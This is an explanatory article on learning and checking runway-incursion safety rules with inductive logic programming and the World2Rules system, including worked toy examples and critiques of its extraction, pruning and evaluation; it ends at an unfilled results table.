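# Learning safety rules for aviation with neuro-symbolic methods, and checking them

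## What a safety rule is and how a program can learn one

A safety rule in aviation is a statement that an arrangement of aircraft, vehicles and runways is unsafe, or a limit on what an aircraft or vehicle may do. For example, no vehicle may cross a runway while an aircraft is landing on it. Regulations and air traffic control manuals contain many such rules, individual airports add their own procedures, and some rules exist only as the habits of experienced controllers and pilots. Software that watches a runway for danger, or plans an aircraft's route across the airfield, needs these rules in explicit form. People can write them by hand, but *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes hand-written rules as incomplete and error-prone, because real rules are complex and depend on context.

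Neuro-symbolic learning is an attempt to recover the rules from records of what happened. Neural models turn raw material, such as accident reports, position tracks and airfield images, into facts. A symbolic program then searches for short if-then rules that fit the facts. Patrikar (2025) mined rules from both trajectories and crash reports in *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, and categorized the work under "unknown-knowns". The label fits because somebody knows these rules, but not in a form that a machine can use.

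Records of routine airport traffic are plentiful, but accidents and near-collisions are rare, and researchers mostly learn about them from written reports. Wang and colleagues use incident reports as cases that a rule must flag and routine traffic as cases that it must not flag. This assumes that routine traffic is safe, so an unreported close call would enter the data as an example of normal operation.

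### Runway incursions

The events discussed here are mostly runway incursions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a runway incursion as any case in which an aircraft, a vehicle or a person is wrongly inside the protected area of a surface meant for landing and take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same definition. It counts an actual collision as an accident and grades incursions by severity from A to D. In Category A, the parties narrowly avoid a collision. In Category B, separation shrinks and there is a significant possibility of collision, which may require an immediate reaction. Category C events leave ample time or distance to avoid a collision. Category D events have no immediate safety consequence, as when a lone vehicle strays onto an empty runway.

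Severity depends on distance and time. A truck crossing ahead of a landing aircraft can be a Category A or Category C incident, depending on how far away the aircraft was. A rule that uses only the conditions "is landing" and "is crossing" cannot distinguish these cases.

### Facts, clauses and examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns rules of this kind. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give the standard vocabulary. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as `landing(A, R)`, "A is landing on runway R". A fact is a predicate applied to actual things: `landing(a1, r1)`. A clause is one if-then rule, with the conclusion on the left and the conditions on the right:

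`unsafe(A, B) :- landing(A, R), crossing(B, R).`

The rule means that A and B are in an unsafe configuration if A is landing on runway R and B is crossing the same runway. The comma means "and", and the capital letters can stand for anything.

An ILP problem has three inputs besides the limits on the search: background facts that describe the situations, positive examples in which the target predicate, here `unsafe`, holds, and negative examples in which it must not hold. The learner proposes a hypothesis, a set of one or more clauses. Most ILP systems make the closed world assumption, which means that whatever the facts do not state or imply counts as false.

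Four invented scenes will serve as data, with predicates modelled loosely on those of World2Rules. All the agents are aircraft except b1, a truck.

| Scene | Background facts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `landing(a1, r1)`, `crossing(b1, r1)`, `vehicle(b1)` | unsafe |
| 2 | `landing(a2, r2)`, `crossing(b2, r2)` | unsafe |
| 3 | `landing(a3, r3)`, `holding_short(b3, r3)` | routine |
| 4 | `landing(a4, r4)`, `crossing(b4, r5)` | routine |

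In scene 3 the other aircraft is waiting at the line before the runway, where it should be. In scene 4 it is crossing a different runway.

A first attempt might be `unsafe(A, B) :- landing(A, R), crossing(B, S)`, with a different letter for each runway. This clause is too general because it doesn't require R and S to be the same runway, so it flags scene 4 as well as both unsafe scenes. Adding conditions can make a clause too specific. For example, `unsafe(A, B) :- landing(A, R), crossing(B, R), vehicle(B)` flags no routine scene, but it misses scene 2, where an aircraft is crossing. Without the vehicle condition, the clause flags only scenes 1 and 2.

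ILP researchers call a hypothesis complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. Both terms apply only to the examples supplied.

A person can see the right clause here at a glance, but a program has to search for it, and even this toy example has a large search space. The bias, meaning the declared limits on which clauses the learner may consider, keeps the space finite. Suppose the bias allows the four predicates in the table as conditions, four variables, three conditions per clause and two clauses per hypothesis. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) gives a formula for the maximum size of such a space. With predicates of at most two arguments, there are 4 × 4² = 64 possible conditions and 43,744 ways to choose between one and three of them. Multiplying by the 4² = 16 ways to fill in the conclusion gives 699,904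 clauses, and so about 245 billion hypotheses of one or two clauses. Most are nonsense or duplicates, but a learner still needs a way to avoid trying them all.

### Popper's loop

Cropper and Morel built Popper, the ILP system that World2Rules uses, and named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher of falsification, because it makes progress by refuting hypotheses. It proposes a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into a constraint that removes a family of other hypotheses from the search. Popper generates hypotheses with a solver for answer set programming, a language for stating constraints that the solver then tries to satisfy, and tests them in the logic programming language Prolog.

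Popper can prune hypotheses because dropping a condition from one of these clauses, or adding another clause, never makes a hypothesis flag fewer cases. If a hypothesis flags a routine scene, every generalisation of it flags that scene too, so Popper can discard them all. If a hypothesis misses an unsafe scene, every specialisation of it also misses that scene, so Popper can discard those as well.

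Popper tries short hypotheses before long ones. Suppose the bias requires both A and B to appear among the conditions. No predicate relates two agents, so the search starts with clauses that have two conditions. With the four scenes, it might run as follows.

- `landing(A, R), crossing(B, S)` covers both unsafe scenes and flags scene 4. Popper removes its generalisations, which include every larger rule set containing this clause. The correct clause is stricter, so it stays.
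- `landing(A, R), vehicle(B)` covers scene 1, misses scene 2 and flags nothing routine. Popper removes its specialisations. One of them is the over-specific clause about crossing vehicles, which drops out without ever being tested.
- `landing(A, R), holding_short(B, R)` covers no unsafe scene and flags scene 3. Popper removes both its generalisations and its specialisations. Since the clause explains no unsafe scene, Popper also rules out larger hypotheses that include it or a specialisation of it, provided that their clauses do not depend on one another.
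- `landing(A, R), crossing(B, R)` covers scenes 1 and 2 and flags neither routine scene. Popper returns it.

Real searches are much bigger; Cropper and Morel report experiments with roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ candidate rules. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes how later versions of Popper also keep promising small programs and look for a union of them that covers all the positive examples. That suits runway safety, where one clause might describe crossing in front of a landing aircraft and another stopping on an active runway.

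The original algorithm guarantees the smallest hypothesis, within the bias, that fits the examples, but that hypothesis is not necessarily the most accurate. Pedro Domingos, whose work Cropper and Dumančić cite, found by proof and in experiments that the usual justification for preferring simpler hypotheses is false if taken literally. That justification is that, of two hypotheses with equal training error, the simpler will probably do better on new cases.

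ILP is attractive for safety work mainly because people can read and edit the rules it produces. An air traffic controller can read the clause above and object to it. An engineer can change or delete one clause and work out the effect, which is close to impossible with the weights of a neural network. Experts also control the bias directly, and the method can learn from a handful of examples. These advantages hold best where a small, agreed vocabulary describes the situation well. However, the rules are somewhat brittle, since changing a single fact from true to false can reverse the verdict.

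Popper's clauses also cannot express "unless". Once a set of facts makes `unsafe` true, adding more facts cannot make it false. To exempt a runway that the tower has closed to traffic, the rule needs a predicate such as `open(R)`, and someone must supply that fact for every runway in use. In *Inductive Learning of Complex Knowledge from Raw Data*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022) list exceptions among the things that learners restricted to such clauses cannot express, and therefore use a richer logic.

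### When a fact is wrong

Classical ILP requires a program that classifies every example correctly, and one wrong fact can make that impossible. Suppose the system that reads the airfield image for scene 3 records b3 as crossing r3 when it was holding short. Scenes 2 and 3 then have the same facts apart from the names but opposite labels, so no clause can separate them. The correct clause flags scene 3, so Popper rejects it and all its generalisations, searches the remaining candidates and returns an empty program.

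Some failures are harder to notice than an empty program. Suppose the vocabulary also included `at_night`, and only scene 3 took place by day. Popper would then return a clause about landing and crossing on the same runway at night. This clause would fit all four scenes but miss every daytime incursion.

Noise-tolerant learners give up the demand for a perfect fit. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, extended Popper into a system named MaxSynth, which minimises a cost:

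cost = number of literals in the hypothesis + false negatives + false positives

A literal is one predicate with its arguments, and a rule's conclusion counts as a literal. The method is based on minimum description length (MDL), the idea that the best hypothesis is the one for which the rules and a list of their exceptions make the shortest total message. Hocquette and colleagues report that the method copes with moderate noise, up to 30%. *HyDI* (2026), which combines deep learning with ILP for classification, gives this tolerance of noise as one of two reasons for choosing Popper.

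The cost function can keep the learner from finding rules for rare accidents, as the toy example shows. The correct clause has three literals and, with scene 3 misread, produces one false positive, for a cost of 4. The empty hypothesis has no literals and misses two unsafe scenes, for a cost of 2. The noise-tolerant learner would therefore learn nothing, and it would do the same on the clean data, where the correct clause costs 3. With twenty unsafe scenes instead of two, the clause would still cost 4 but the empty hypothesis would cost 20, so the learner would choose the clause. In general, adding a clause lowers the cost only if it covers more otherwise uncovered positive examples than the sum of its literals and the false positives it adds. A dangerous pattern that appears in only two or three reports will not meet this condition. Hocquette and colleagues note that the three terms can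 be weighted differently, and a safety application would presumably give misses a high weight. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) replaces the cost with a Bayesian one and reports that it needs less data, with similar results on noisy examples.

This line of work mostly concerns wrong labels, but in runway data the label is often the more dependable part, because an incident report describes an actual incident. The errors are in the background facts. Cropper and Dumančić note that most ILP systems assume these facts are perfect, and they call this a major limitation. A learner that tolerates noise can treat an occasional wrong fact as one more exception. It has little protection against systematic errors, such as when an image model regularly labels holding short as crossing, because these errors look like a pattern.

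### What neural models add, and what they risk

ILP cannot take a report or a picture as input, so another component has to do the grounding, that is, determine which predicates are true of the actual aircraft and runways. A neuro-symbolic system combines neural models, which do the grounding, with explicit logic.

In a pipeline, an already trained neural model extracts the facts, and the ILP learner learns rules from them. The two can also be trained together, as in NSIL, the system of Cunnington and colleagues. NSIL alternates between training a neural network against the current rules and using the network's predictions to build weighted examples, from which it learns new rules. On puzzles made from images of handwritten digits, the network learned to recognise the digits although the training data labelled only the answer to each puzzle. Joint training lets the rules correct how the network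 extracts facts. A pipeline does not do this unless its designers add a way to do so, but it can use a large pretrained model unchanged, which matters when there are only a few hundred accident reports to learn from.

Using a language model to extract facts from reports gives ILP access to evidence that no one would encode by hand. However, the model may invent a relation that the report does not contain, and Wang and colleagues list such hallucinated predicates among the reasons why neural proposals alone are not enough. Omissions are harder to spot. A report may not mention that the second aircraft had stopped short of the line, because its readers would take that for granted, and ILP would then treat the missing fact as false under the closed world assumption. Neural models can also set the bias, as in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025). This saves expert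 labour, but the learned rules cannot draw a distinction if the predicate for it is missing from the vocabulary.

### How to check a learned rule

The clause that Popper found for the four scenes fits its training examples perfectly. This is only weak evidence that the clause holds for other scenes, because classical Popper returns only perfect fits. A rule is negative-safe if it flags none of the negative examples it was run on, so this property also depends on the examples.

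Testing on held-out cases, which were not used for learning, is more informative. Three figures summarise such a test. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the rules flag. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If a rule set flags 6 of 10 unsafe scenes and none of 10 routine ones, its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 75%.

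Precision depends heavily on the mix of unsafe and routine scenes. Rules that catch 90% of unsafe scenes and wrongly flag 1% of routine ones have a precision of about 99% on a test with equal numbers of each. In traffic with one unsafe scene for every 10,000 routine ones, the same rules raise about 100 false alarms for each true one, and their precision falls below 1%. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although missing a collision on a runway is worse than giving a needless warning.

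One can also analyse a rule set without examples. The rules are then complete if they give a verdict in every situation they are meant to cover, and consistent if they never give contradictory verdicts. In ILP, the same terms name different properties. The rules are symmetric if swapping two agents does not change the verdict when their order should not matter. The learned clause is not symmetric, because it yields `unsafe(a1, b1)` but not `unsafe(b1, a1)`, so a monitor that put the truck first would raise no alarm.

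A stricter test compares the rules with a requirement, a condition that a regulation, standard or procedure sets independently of the data. For example, a requirement might be that no two agents may be on the same runway while either is landing or taking off. If each of two agents can be landing, taking off, crossing, stopped on the runway or holding short of it, there are 25 combinations, and 12 of them break the requirement. The learned clause, perfect on its training data, flags only one. Model checking automates this kind of comparison by going through every state of a model and reporting any that violates the stated property. For models too large to enumerate, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish whether the property holds. Both methods cover only what is in the model, and the model in this example has no intersecting runways.

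In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. Validation checks whether both the requirement and the system are right for the actual use. A monitor could flag all 12 forbidden combinations and still be useless because its warning comes too late for the pilot to act. The literature on learned rules uses "verification" more loosely. Wang and colleagues describe ILP as a "verification layer", but this layer establishes that the rules agree with the extracted examples.

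Approval is a decision by an authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, that a particular system may do a particular job in service. The authority can consider test results and proofs, but it must also consider how the developers built the system, who will act on its output and what happens when it fails.

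## World2Rules: learning runway rules from incident reports and traffic records

World2Rules runs Popper on facts about real airports. Wang and colleagues built it at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and presented it at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in May 2026. Pretrained neural models turn written reports of runway incursions and recordings of ordinary ground traffic into facts. Repeated runs of Popper then filter the facts and produce the rules. From 300 reports, the team obtained 15 rules, with an F1 score of 94% on their own test set.

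The target predicate is `collision(A, B)`, which corresponds to `unsafe(A, B)` in the toy example. It also covers potential collisions and losses of separation, so a near miss counts as a positive example.

### Incident reports and routine traffic

World2Rules takes its positive examples from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) source of accident and incident reports. Its negative examples come from Amelia, a dataset of airport ground traffic that the same laboratory helped build.

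The FAA distributes a live stream of position reports for aircraft and vehicles on and near airports. *Amelia* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset recorded from this stream at 42 US airports since December 2022, which takes up about 9.19 terabytes compressed. (The World2Rules paper uses the name Amelia-48.) The raw reports are noisy and arrive at irregular intervals. To clean them, the team keeps only those from inside a three-dimensional fence around each airport and within 2,000 feet of the ground, then interpolates them to one position per second. Each row of the table gives the time and the agent's identifier, type, position, altitude, speed and heading, and shows whether the point was interpolated.

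The agent type is usually missing. In a sample of 15 days per airport, Navarro and colleagues count about 709,000 aircraft, 90,000 vehicles and 7.63 million agents of unknown type, and they attribute the missing types to the FAA service. That is about 12,000 unknown agents per airport per day, more than any airport handles, so many of them are probably fragments or duplicates of other tracks. The table also contains no radio calls or clearances, so runway crossings made with and without permission look the same in it.

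Two years of traffic at 42 airports will include some real incursions, and Navarro and colleagues suggest mining the data for them. Patrikar, who built a prototype of World2Rules in 2025, took care to keep such events out of the routine data. He also chose incident reports from years that do not overlap with the recordings. Incursions are so rare that a few hundred random scenes would be unlikely to contain one anyway. How the scenes are converted into facts is a bigger concern.

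The reports and the recordings are unpaired, so they need not come from the same airport, year or event. The data may include a report of a near-collision in California and a recording of an uneventful morning in Boston. This makes the data easy to collect, because nobody has to find the recording of a particular incident, but the system never compares an incident with the same aircraft's normal behavior a minute earlier.

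### The ten conditions that a rule can use

Domain experts fixed the vocabulary in advance. Wang and colleagues count 13 predicates, but three only state the target and label the examples, which leaves ten that can appear as conditions in a rule. Nine of these were already in Patrikar's prototype, and his prompts to the language model define them. World2Rules added the tenth, `on_taxiway`.

| Predicate | Meaning |
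|---|---|
| `landing_runway(A, R)` | A is in motion and landing on R, from five miles out or closer |
| `takeoff_runway(A, R)` | A is in motion and taking off from R |
| `cross_runway(A, R)` | A is crossing R |
| `on_taxiway(A)` | A is on a taxiway |
| `holding_short_runway(A, R)` | A is waiting outside R and has not crossed the hold line |
| `holding_on_runway(A, R)` | A is holding on R, either lined up for take-off or after landing |
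| `on_extended_area_runway(A, R)` | A is on the approach or extended centre line of R, but not on R itself |
| `parallel_runways(R, S)` | R and S are parallel |
| `intersecting_runways(R, S)` | R and S intersect |
| `same_runway(R, S)` | R and S are the same runway |

Each condition about agents describes a single moment, and most are coarse. For example, `landing_runway` is true both of an aircraft about to touch down and of one five miles out, which is about two minutes from landing at a typical approach speed of 140 knots. No predicate records speed, the distance between two agents or the controller's instructions. An agent can be an aircraft, a helicopter or a vehicle, and no predicate distinguishes them, so World2Rules cannot learn a rule that applies only to trucks.

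### From an incident report to facts

A near miss at New York's JFK airport on 12 March 2026 can illustrate the extraction. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), whose Bridges-2 computer the team used, recounts it in *World2Rules Uses Robotics Institute’s Amelia-42 Dataset to Learn Rules* (2026). An Air Canada jet had just landed, and the controller told its crew to wait before crossing a runway where an EVA Air jet was landing. The crew acknowledged the instruction but immediately began moving. The controller called "Stop stop stop stop", the Air Canada jet stopped, and the EVA jet went past.

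The system attaches a description of the airport to each report before the language model processes it. Patrikar's example, for John Wayne Airport in California, gives the names, dimensions and orientation of its two parallel runways. The model first lists the entities in the report, such as aircraft and runways, and the relations between them. It then writes the input for Popper, which consists of the background facts, the examples and the bias file, which declares the predicates that a rule may use. Experts set the remaining limits, such as the maximum clause length. In the prototype, a single query to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced both the list and the Popper input, and listing the entities also served as a reasoning step before the model wrote any logic.

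Patrikar's prompt presents the task as faithful conversion from one format to another. The model may use only the listed predicates and may not add information missing from the report. It must describe only the final, dangerous configuration. Every name must end with the report's number, so that aircraft a1 in one report is not confused with a1 in another when the system later pools the facts.

If the JFK near miss were report 501, with the Air Canada jet as a1 and the EVA jet as a2, the extraction might look like this:

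```
landing_runway(a2_501, r1_501).
cross_runway(a1_501, r1_501).
pos(collision(a1_501, a2_501)).
```

The first two lines are background facts and the third is the positive example. They leave out most of the story, including the instruction to wait, the crew's acknowledgement and the controller's call to stop. An investigator would probably begin with the instruction, since the crew's failure to follow it caused the incident, but the vocabulary has no term for it.

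Even these three lines require a judgement. PSC's account does not establish whether the Air Canada jet had passed the hold line when it stopped. If it had not, `holding_short_runway(a1_501, r1_501)` would be more accurate, and the report would look like an ordinary scene in which one aircraft waits while another lands. A model could also record the Air Canada jet as landing, since it had just landed, although it had finished landing before the danger arose.

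The naming convention can also introduce an error. Patrikar's prompt gives `r4_101` as the correct name for runway 4R in report 101, omitting the R that distinguishes it from a parallel runway 4L. If a model followed this pattern exactly for an airport with both runways, it would give them the same name, and an aircraft on one would appear to be in the way of an aircraft landing on the other.

### From recorded tracks to facts

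For a routine scene, the system draws the recorded tracks on an image of the airport and labels each runway with its identifier, such as 31L. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then lists the entities and writes facts using the same predicates. If aircraft b1 is waiting short of a runway while b2 lands on it, the output should contain those two facts and the negative example `neg(collision(b1, b2))`.

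Patrikar's prototype did this step without a neural model. It used geofences, which are boundaries on a map. A user set limits for each predicate, and the program used them to assign predicates to the agents in each frame. A misplaced geofence produces the same error every time, and an engineer can find the boundary and move it. Errors by a vision-language model are harder to trace. But geofences take work at every new airport, and Patrikar suggested other grounding methods to make the system more general.

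The change to images discards precision that the data already had. Amelia gives every agent's speed and position as numbers, so a program can tell whether an aircraft on a runway is crossing it or has stopped by checking whether its speed is near zero. The model has to infer this from a picture of the tracks.

Using different models for the two sources creates another risk. Suppose the language model often produces `on_extended_area_runway` from reports, but the vision-language model almost never does, perhaps because the images show little of the approach path. Popper could then use this predicate to tell reports from images, whether or not it is related to danger. The resulting rule would be negative-safe because the predicate was missing from the negative examples, even if the configuration occurred at those airports all day.

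Patrikar's thesis and the World2Rules paper use "positive" and "negative" in opposite ways. Patrikar calls the crash reports negative data (bad experience) and the routine tracks positive data (good experience). World2Rules follows the usage of inductive logic programming, so a collision is a positive example. The files that Patrikar's prototype generated already followed this convention and marked collisions with `pos`.

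### Checking each extraction and each pair

Wang and colleagues leave Popper itself unchanged. Their contribution is a procedure of four levels around it, which removes doubtful facts and rules.

Level 1 checks that each extraction is valid in form and makes sense. If an extraction fails, the neural model tries again, and after three failed attempts in total the system discards the report or scene. In the prototype, the repeated query included notes on what had gone wrong. The check can catch a predicate that is not on the list, or a runway that appears in a fact but not among the entities. It is less likely to catch a plausible mistake, such as "crossing" instead of "holding short", because both are valid and only the report or image can show which is right.

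At Level 2, the system pairs one report with one routine scene and runs Popper on this pair alone. It keeps the pair only if Popper finds a hypothesis that covers every positive example and no negative one. Suppose the system pairs the JFK report with the scene in which b1 waits short of the runway while b2 lands. Popper can separate them with a clause about landing and crossing on the same runway, so the system keeps the pair. If the language model had recorded the Air Canada jet as holding short, the incident and the routine scene would contain the same facts with opposite labels, so no clause could separate them and the system would drop the pair.

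Level 2 therefore catches some extractions that omit what made an event dangerous, but it can also drop accurate reports. The vocabulary cannot express an aircraft's speed, so an incident that was dangerous because of speed may look identical to the routine scene. Whether the report is dropped depends partly on luck, because it could pass if compared with a scene in which two aircraft were only taxiing.

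An invented fact, by contrast, can help a pair pass. Popper has to find a rule that covers one incident and excludes one scene, which takes only a single usable difference between them, and a hallucinated relation in the report can provide it. Because this level tests for contradictions, it does not catch false facts that contradict nothing.

### Combining the pairs

Level 3 builds one large learning problem out of the surviving pairs. It starts with an empty collection and adds pairs one at a time, in chronological order of the reports. After each addition, Popper learns a hypothesis from scratch on everything collected so far. The system accepts the new pair only if Popper finds a non-empty hypothesis that classifies every example correctly. With 300 pairs, this takes 300 runs of Popper, on top of the 300 at Level 2.

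According to the paper's text, if a pair makes the whole set inconsistent, the system removes examples from that pair until the set is consistent again, and keeps the rest. If that fails, it discards the pair. The pseudocode skips the whole pair without first trying to remove examples, so someone who rebuilt the system from it could end up with different training data.

The procedure assumes that the pairs already in the collection are more reliable than the next one. This can go wrong if, for example, the first pair contains an accurate report of an aircraft holding on a runway while another lands, but the vision-language model has recorded an aircraft in the routine scene as crossing when it was holding short. The pair passes Level 2 because a clause about holding on the runway separates the report from the routine scene. The collection then contains a negative example in which one aircraft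 lands while another crosses the same runway.

The facts in the JFK report match this negative example, so Popper cannot find a rule that covers one without covering the other, and the system removes the JFK incident. It also removes every later report with the same facts, so one misread image excludes a whole class of runway incursion.

Sometimes Popper finds a clause despite the conflict, and the result may be worse. The airport descriptions supply facts about parallel and intersecting runways for many reports. If the JFK facts include `parallel_runways` and the misread scene comes from an airport with a single runway, Popper can return a clause that flags crossing in front of a landing aircraft only at airports with parallel runways. This clause is 100% accurate on the collection but includes an irrelevant condition.

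Wang and colleagues recognise that the order of the pairs matters and provide a fallback. If the system discards more than a fraction ρ of the pairs, it starts again with the pairs in random order. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times and keeps the attempt that accepted the most pairs. This would very likely work in the example. If there are 20 crossing reports and one misread scene, the misread scene has a 1 in 21 chance of coming first in a random order. Otherwise, a crossing report comes first and the system discards the misread scene instead.

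However, the system reshuffles the pairs only if the first attempt loses enough of them. Losing 20 out of 300 is 6.7%, so if ρ were 10%, the system would accept the first attempt and never find the better order. The paper gives no value for ρ. Wang and colleagues describe the result as in effect the largest mutually consistent collection, but a procedure that adds pairs one by one and tries a limited number of orders cannot guarantee this.

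Consistency is also a weaker standard than correctness. If most of the extractions are accurate, choosing the largest consistent collection is reasonable because it will tend to leave out the inaccurate ones. This fails when the errors are consistent with each other. If the vision-language model regularly makes the same misreading, the collection could leave out the real crossing incidents instead.

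### Pruning the rules

Level 4 deletes rules with little support. The support of a rule is the number of positive examples that it covers by itself, together with the background facts. The system keeps a rule r only if

support(r) ≥ 0.20 × support of the best-supported rule

If the best rule covers 60 positive examples, the threshold is 0.20 × 60 = 12, and the system deletes a rule that covers 11. The invented rule set below shows a possible effect.

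| Rule | Positives covered | Covered by no other rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common incursion | 60 | 46 | kept |
| Variant of the common incursion | 15 | 1 | kept |
| Rare incursion | 11 | 11 | deleted |

The variant covers only one incident that the other rules don't, but it stays because support counts every incident a rule covers, including those that other rules also cover. The rule for the rare incursion could be entirely correct, and no other rule explains its 11 incidents, so without it the final rules miss all 11.

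The threshold also rises with the number of positives that the best rule covers. If the common incursion accounted for 55 positives instead of 60, the threshold would be exactly 11 and the rare rule would survive. One more report of the common incursion would raise the threshold to 11.2 and delete the rare rule. So adding data can remove a valid rule that the system had already learned. Wang and colleagues observed that the number of final rules does not rise steadily as they add reports. They attribute this to pruning, which they interpret as removing redundant or weakly supported rules. Losing rare but valid rules would produce the same pattern.

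Pruning makes sense because Level 3 forces Popper to cover every positive example that it accepts, including any that rest on a mistaken extraction, and Popper may need an odd clause to do so. A random mistake rarely occurs more than once or twice in the same form, so low support is a fair sign that a clause comes from a mistake, but a clause describing a rare accident would also have low support.

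MaxSynth, the noise-tolerant version of Popper, would keep the rare rule. A three-literal clause that covers 11 otherwise unexplained incidents and no routine scene lowers the cost in its cost function by 8, however common the other incursions are. Another option is to show the low-support rules to a controller. The final set has only 15 rules and each takes a few seconds to read, so reviewing the discarded ones would probably not be much work.

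Deleting a rule cannot make the remaining rules flag more scenes, so Wang and colleagues can prove that the pruned set stays negative-safe on the accepted examples.

### Three of the fifteen rules

Wang and colleagues print three rules as a sample. With A and B as the agents and R and S as the runways, in place of the numbered variables in the paper, they are:

```
collision(A, B) :- landing_runway(B, R), same_runway(S, R), holding_on_runway(A, S).
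collision(A, B) :- landing_runway(B, R), cross_runway(A, R).
collision(A, B) :- on_extended_area_runway(B, R), landing_runway(A, S), same_runway(R, S).
```

Under the rule about `holding_on_runway`, two agents are in danger if one is landing on a runway while the other is holding on it. Patrikar defines the predicate to cover both an aircraft that has lined up and is waiting to take off and one that has landed but not yet left the runway.

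The rule uses two runway variables, R and S, connected by `same_runway`. This is useful because every runway has two names, one for each direction. The main runway at John Wayne Airport is 2L from one end and 20R from the other, and a report may use both. But the rule works only if the background contains the matching `same_runway` fact. Even when both aircraft are on a runway that the facts call `r1`, Popper needs `same_runway(r1, r1)`, which a person is unlikely to think of writing down. The order of the names also matters, unless the background states that the relation works both ways.

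Under the `cross_runway` rule, two agents are in danger if one is landing on a runway that the other is crossing. Popper found the same clause for the four invented scenes, apart from the predicate names and the order of the two agents. Applied to the facts from the JFK near miss, the rule yields `collision(a1_501, a2_501)`. A monitor could report which aircraft were involved and which condition each one met.

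The `on_extended_area_runway` rule treats two agents as in danger if one is landing on a runway while the other is on the extended area of the same runway. Wang and colleagues describe it as two aircraft on the extended area, one landing and one already present. The printed clause is broader because it requires only the second agent to be on the extended area. Patrikar's definition of that area includes the approach, so the rule can also apply to two aircraft coming in to land one behind the other. The danger then depends on the gap between them, but the rule flags the pair at any distance.

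That clause also doesn't require A and B to be different aircraft. An aircraft on final approach is both landing on the runway and on the runway's extended area. If the background contains `same_runway(r1, r1)`, the clause implies that the aircraft is in danger of colliding with itself. Software that applies the rules can avoid this by testing only pairs of different agents, but its developers have to know that this restriction is necessary.

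### Adding time

All three rules describe a situation at a single moment, but a warning is most useful before that situation occurs. In *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks*, the university's own account of the project, Lindahl (2026) writes that the team wants to use a forecasting model to predict where each aircraft is going. The system would then flag any predicted scene that breaks a rule and name the rule. Lindahl also writes that the system learns its rules from the Amelia dataset, but Amelia supplies only the routine scenes. The information about danger comes from the incident reports.

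The forecasting model is Amelia-TF, which Navarro and colleagues released with the dataset. It takes ten seconds of movement and predicts the next 50. With a separate model for each of ten airports, the average error in the final position was about 54 metres. When the team trained the model on a single airport and tested it on all ten, the average rose to about 108 metres. The main runway at John Wayne Airport is 46 metres wide, so an error of this size can put an aircraft on the runway when it will actually stop at the hold line, and that changes which predicates are true. The 50-second forecasts are therefore rather imprecise input for rules that depend on which side of a line an aircraft is on. Forecasts over 20 seconds have smaller errors but leave less time to act.

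Haichuan Wang, the first author of the World2Rules paper, published a master's thesis titled *Data-Driven Representation and Reasoning for Aviation Safety* in July 2026. Wang (2026) argues that raw tracks are not enough because the meaning of an aircraft's motion depends on the runways, taxiways and hold lines around it. One component of the thesis aligns each track with a graph of the airport surface, in which lines represent the paths that aircraft follow and nodes represent points along them. It then estimates which way an aircraft will go next, where its route may conflict with another aircraft's, and how long it will take to reach a given node.

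These estimates contain much of what the ten predicates lack. Two aircraft that will reach a runway crossing in 10 and 12 seconds have a problem, but they may not if the second will arrive in 90 seconds. World2Rules could represent both cases with the same two facts, `landing_runway` and `cross_runway`. A predicate such as "arrives at the same node within 15 seconds" would let Popper learn the difference, although someone would have to choose the 15-second threshold or find a way to learn it. Wang presents the surface graph and World2Rules as separate components of a broader framework.

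Another component, Critical Scenario Identification, uses real runway-incursion reports to test whether models can identify the agents and moments that matter in an interaction. World2Rules does not face this problem for its positive examples, because the incident reports already identify the two aircraft involved. A monitor at a busy airport would have to detect which aircraft matter, and when, among all the traffic on the field.

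## World2Rules: what its tests and proof establish

World2Rules got its F1 score of 94% on 38 runway incursion scenarios that Wang and colleagues kept out of the training data. Twenty-eight are real Category A or B incursions, including the 2023 near-collision at JFK. The team created the other ten to cover common dangerous patterns, such as an aircraft that fails to leave a runway before the next one arrives.

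The first limitation Wang and colleagues list is the small test set. They explain that few public accounts of serious incursions contain enough detail to turn into facts. Serious incursions are also rare. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites official figures of 1,758 US incursions in fiscal year 2024, of which only nine were Category A or B. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports 13 such incursions in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would take about three years for 28 real cases to occur.

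The team wrote the facts for each test scenario by hand, without a language or vision-language model, producing 44 positive and 44 negative examples. The test therefore measures how well the rules work when the facts are correct. It measures extraction only indirectly, through the rules learned from the extracted facts. A working monitor would have to extract its own facts. If it got each fact right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get both facts for a two-condition rule right about 90% of the time. A recall of 88.6% would then fall to about 80%.

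Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of rules by hand, using the same predicates, and it classified all 88 examples correctly. They don't treat it as a competitor, which is fair because they could see the answers. But it shows that the predicates were sufficient for this test, so when the learned rules miss a test case, the cause is the training data or the learning procedure.

### The scores as counts

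The 15 rules that World2Rules learned from 300 reports have a recall of 88.6% and perfect precision. That recall is 39 of the 44 unsafe examples, so the rules missed five. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

which gives 78/83, or 94.0%. The same formula recovers the counts behind the other scores, if the team scored each rule set once on all 88 examples. The table adds an imaginary rule that flags everything.

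| Rules | F1 | Unsafe examples caught (of 44) | False alarms (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
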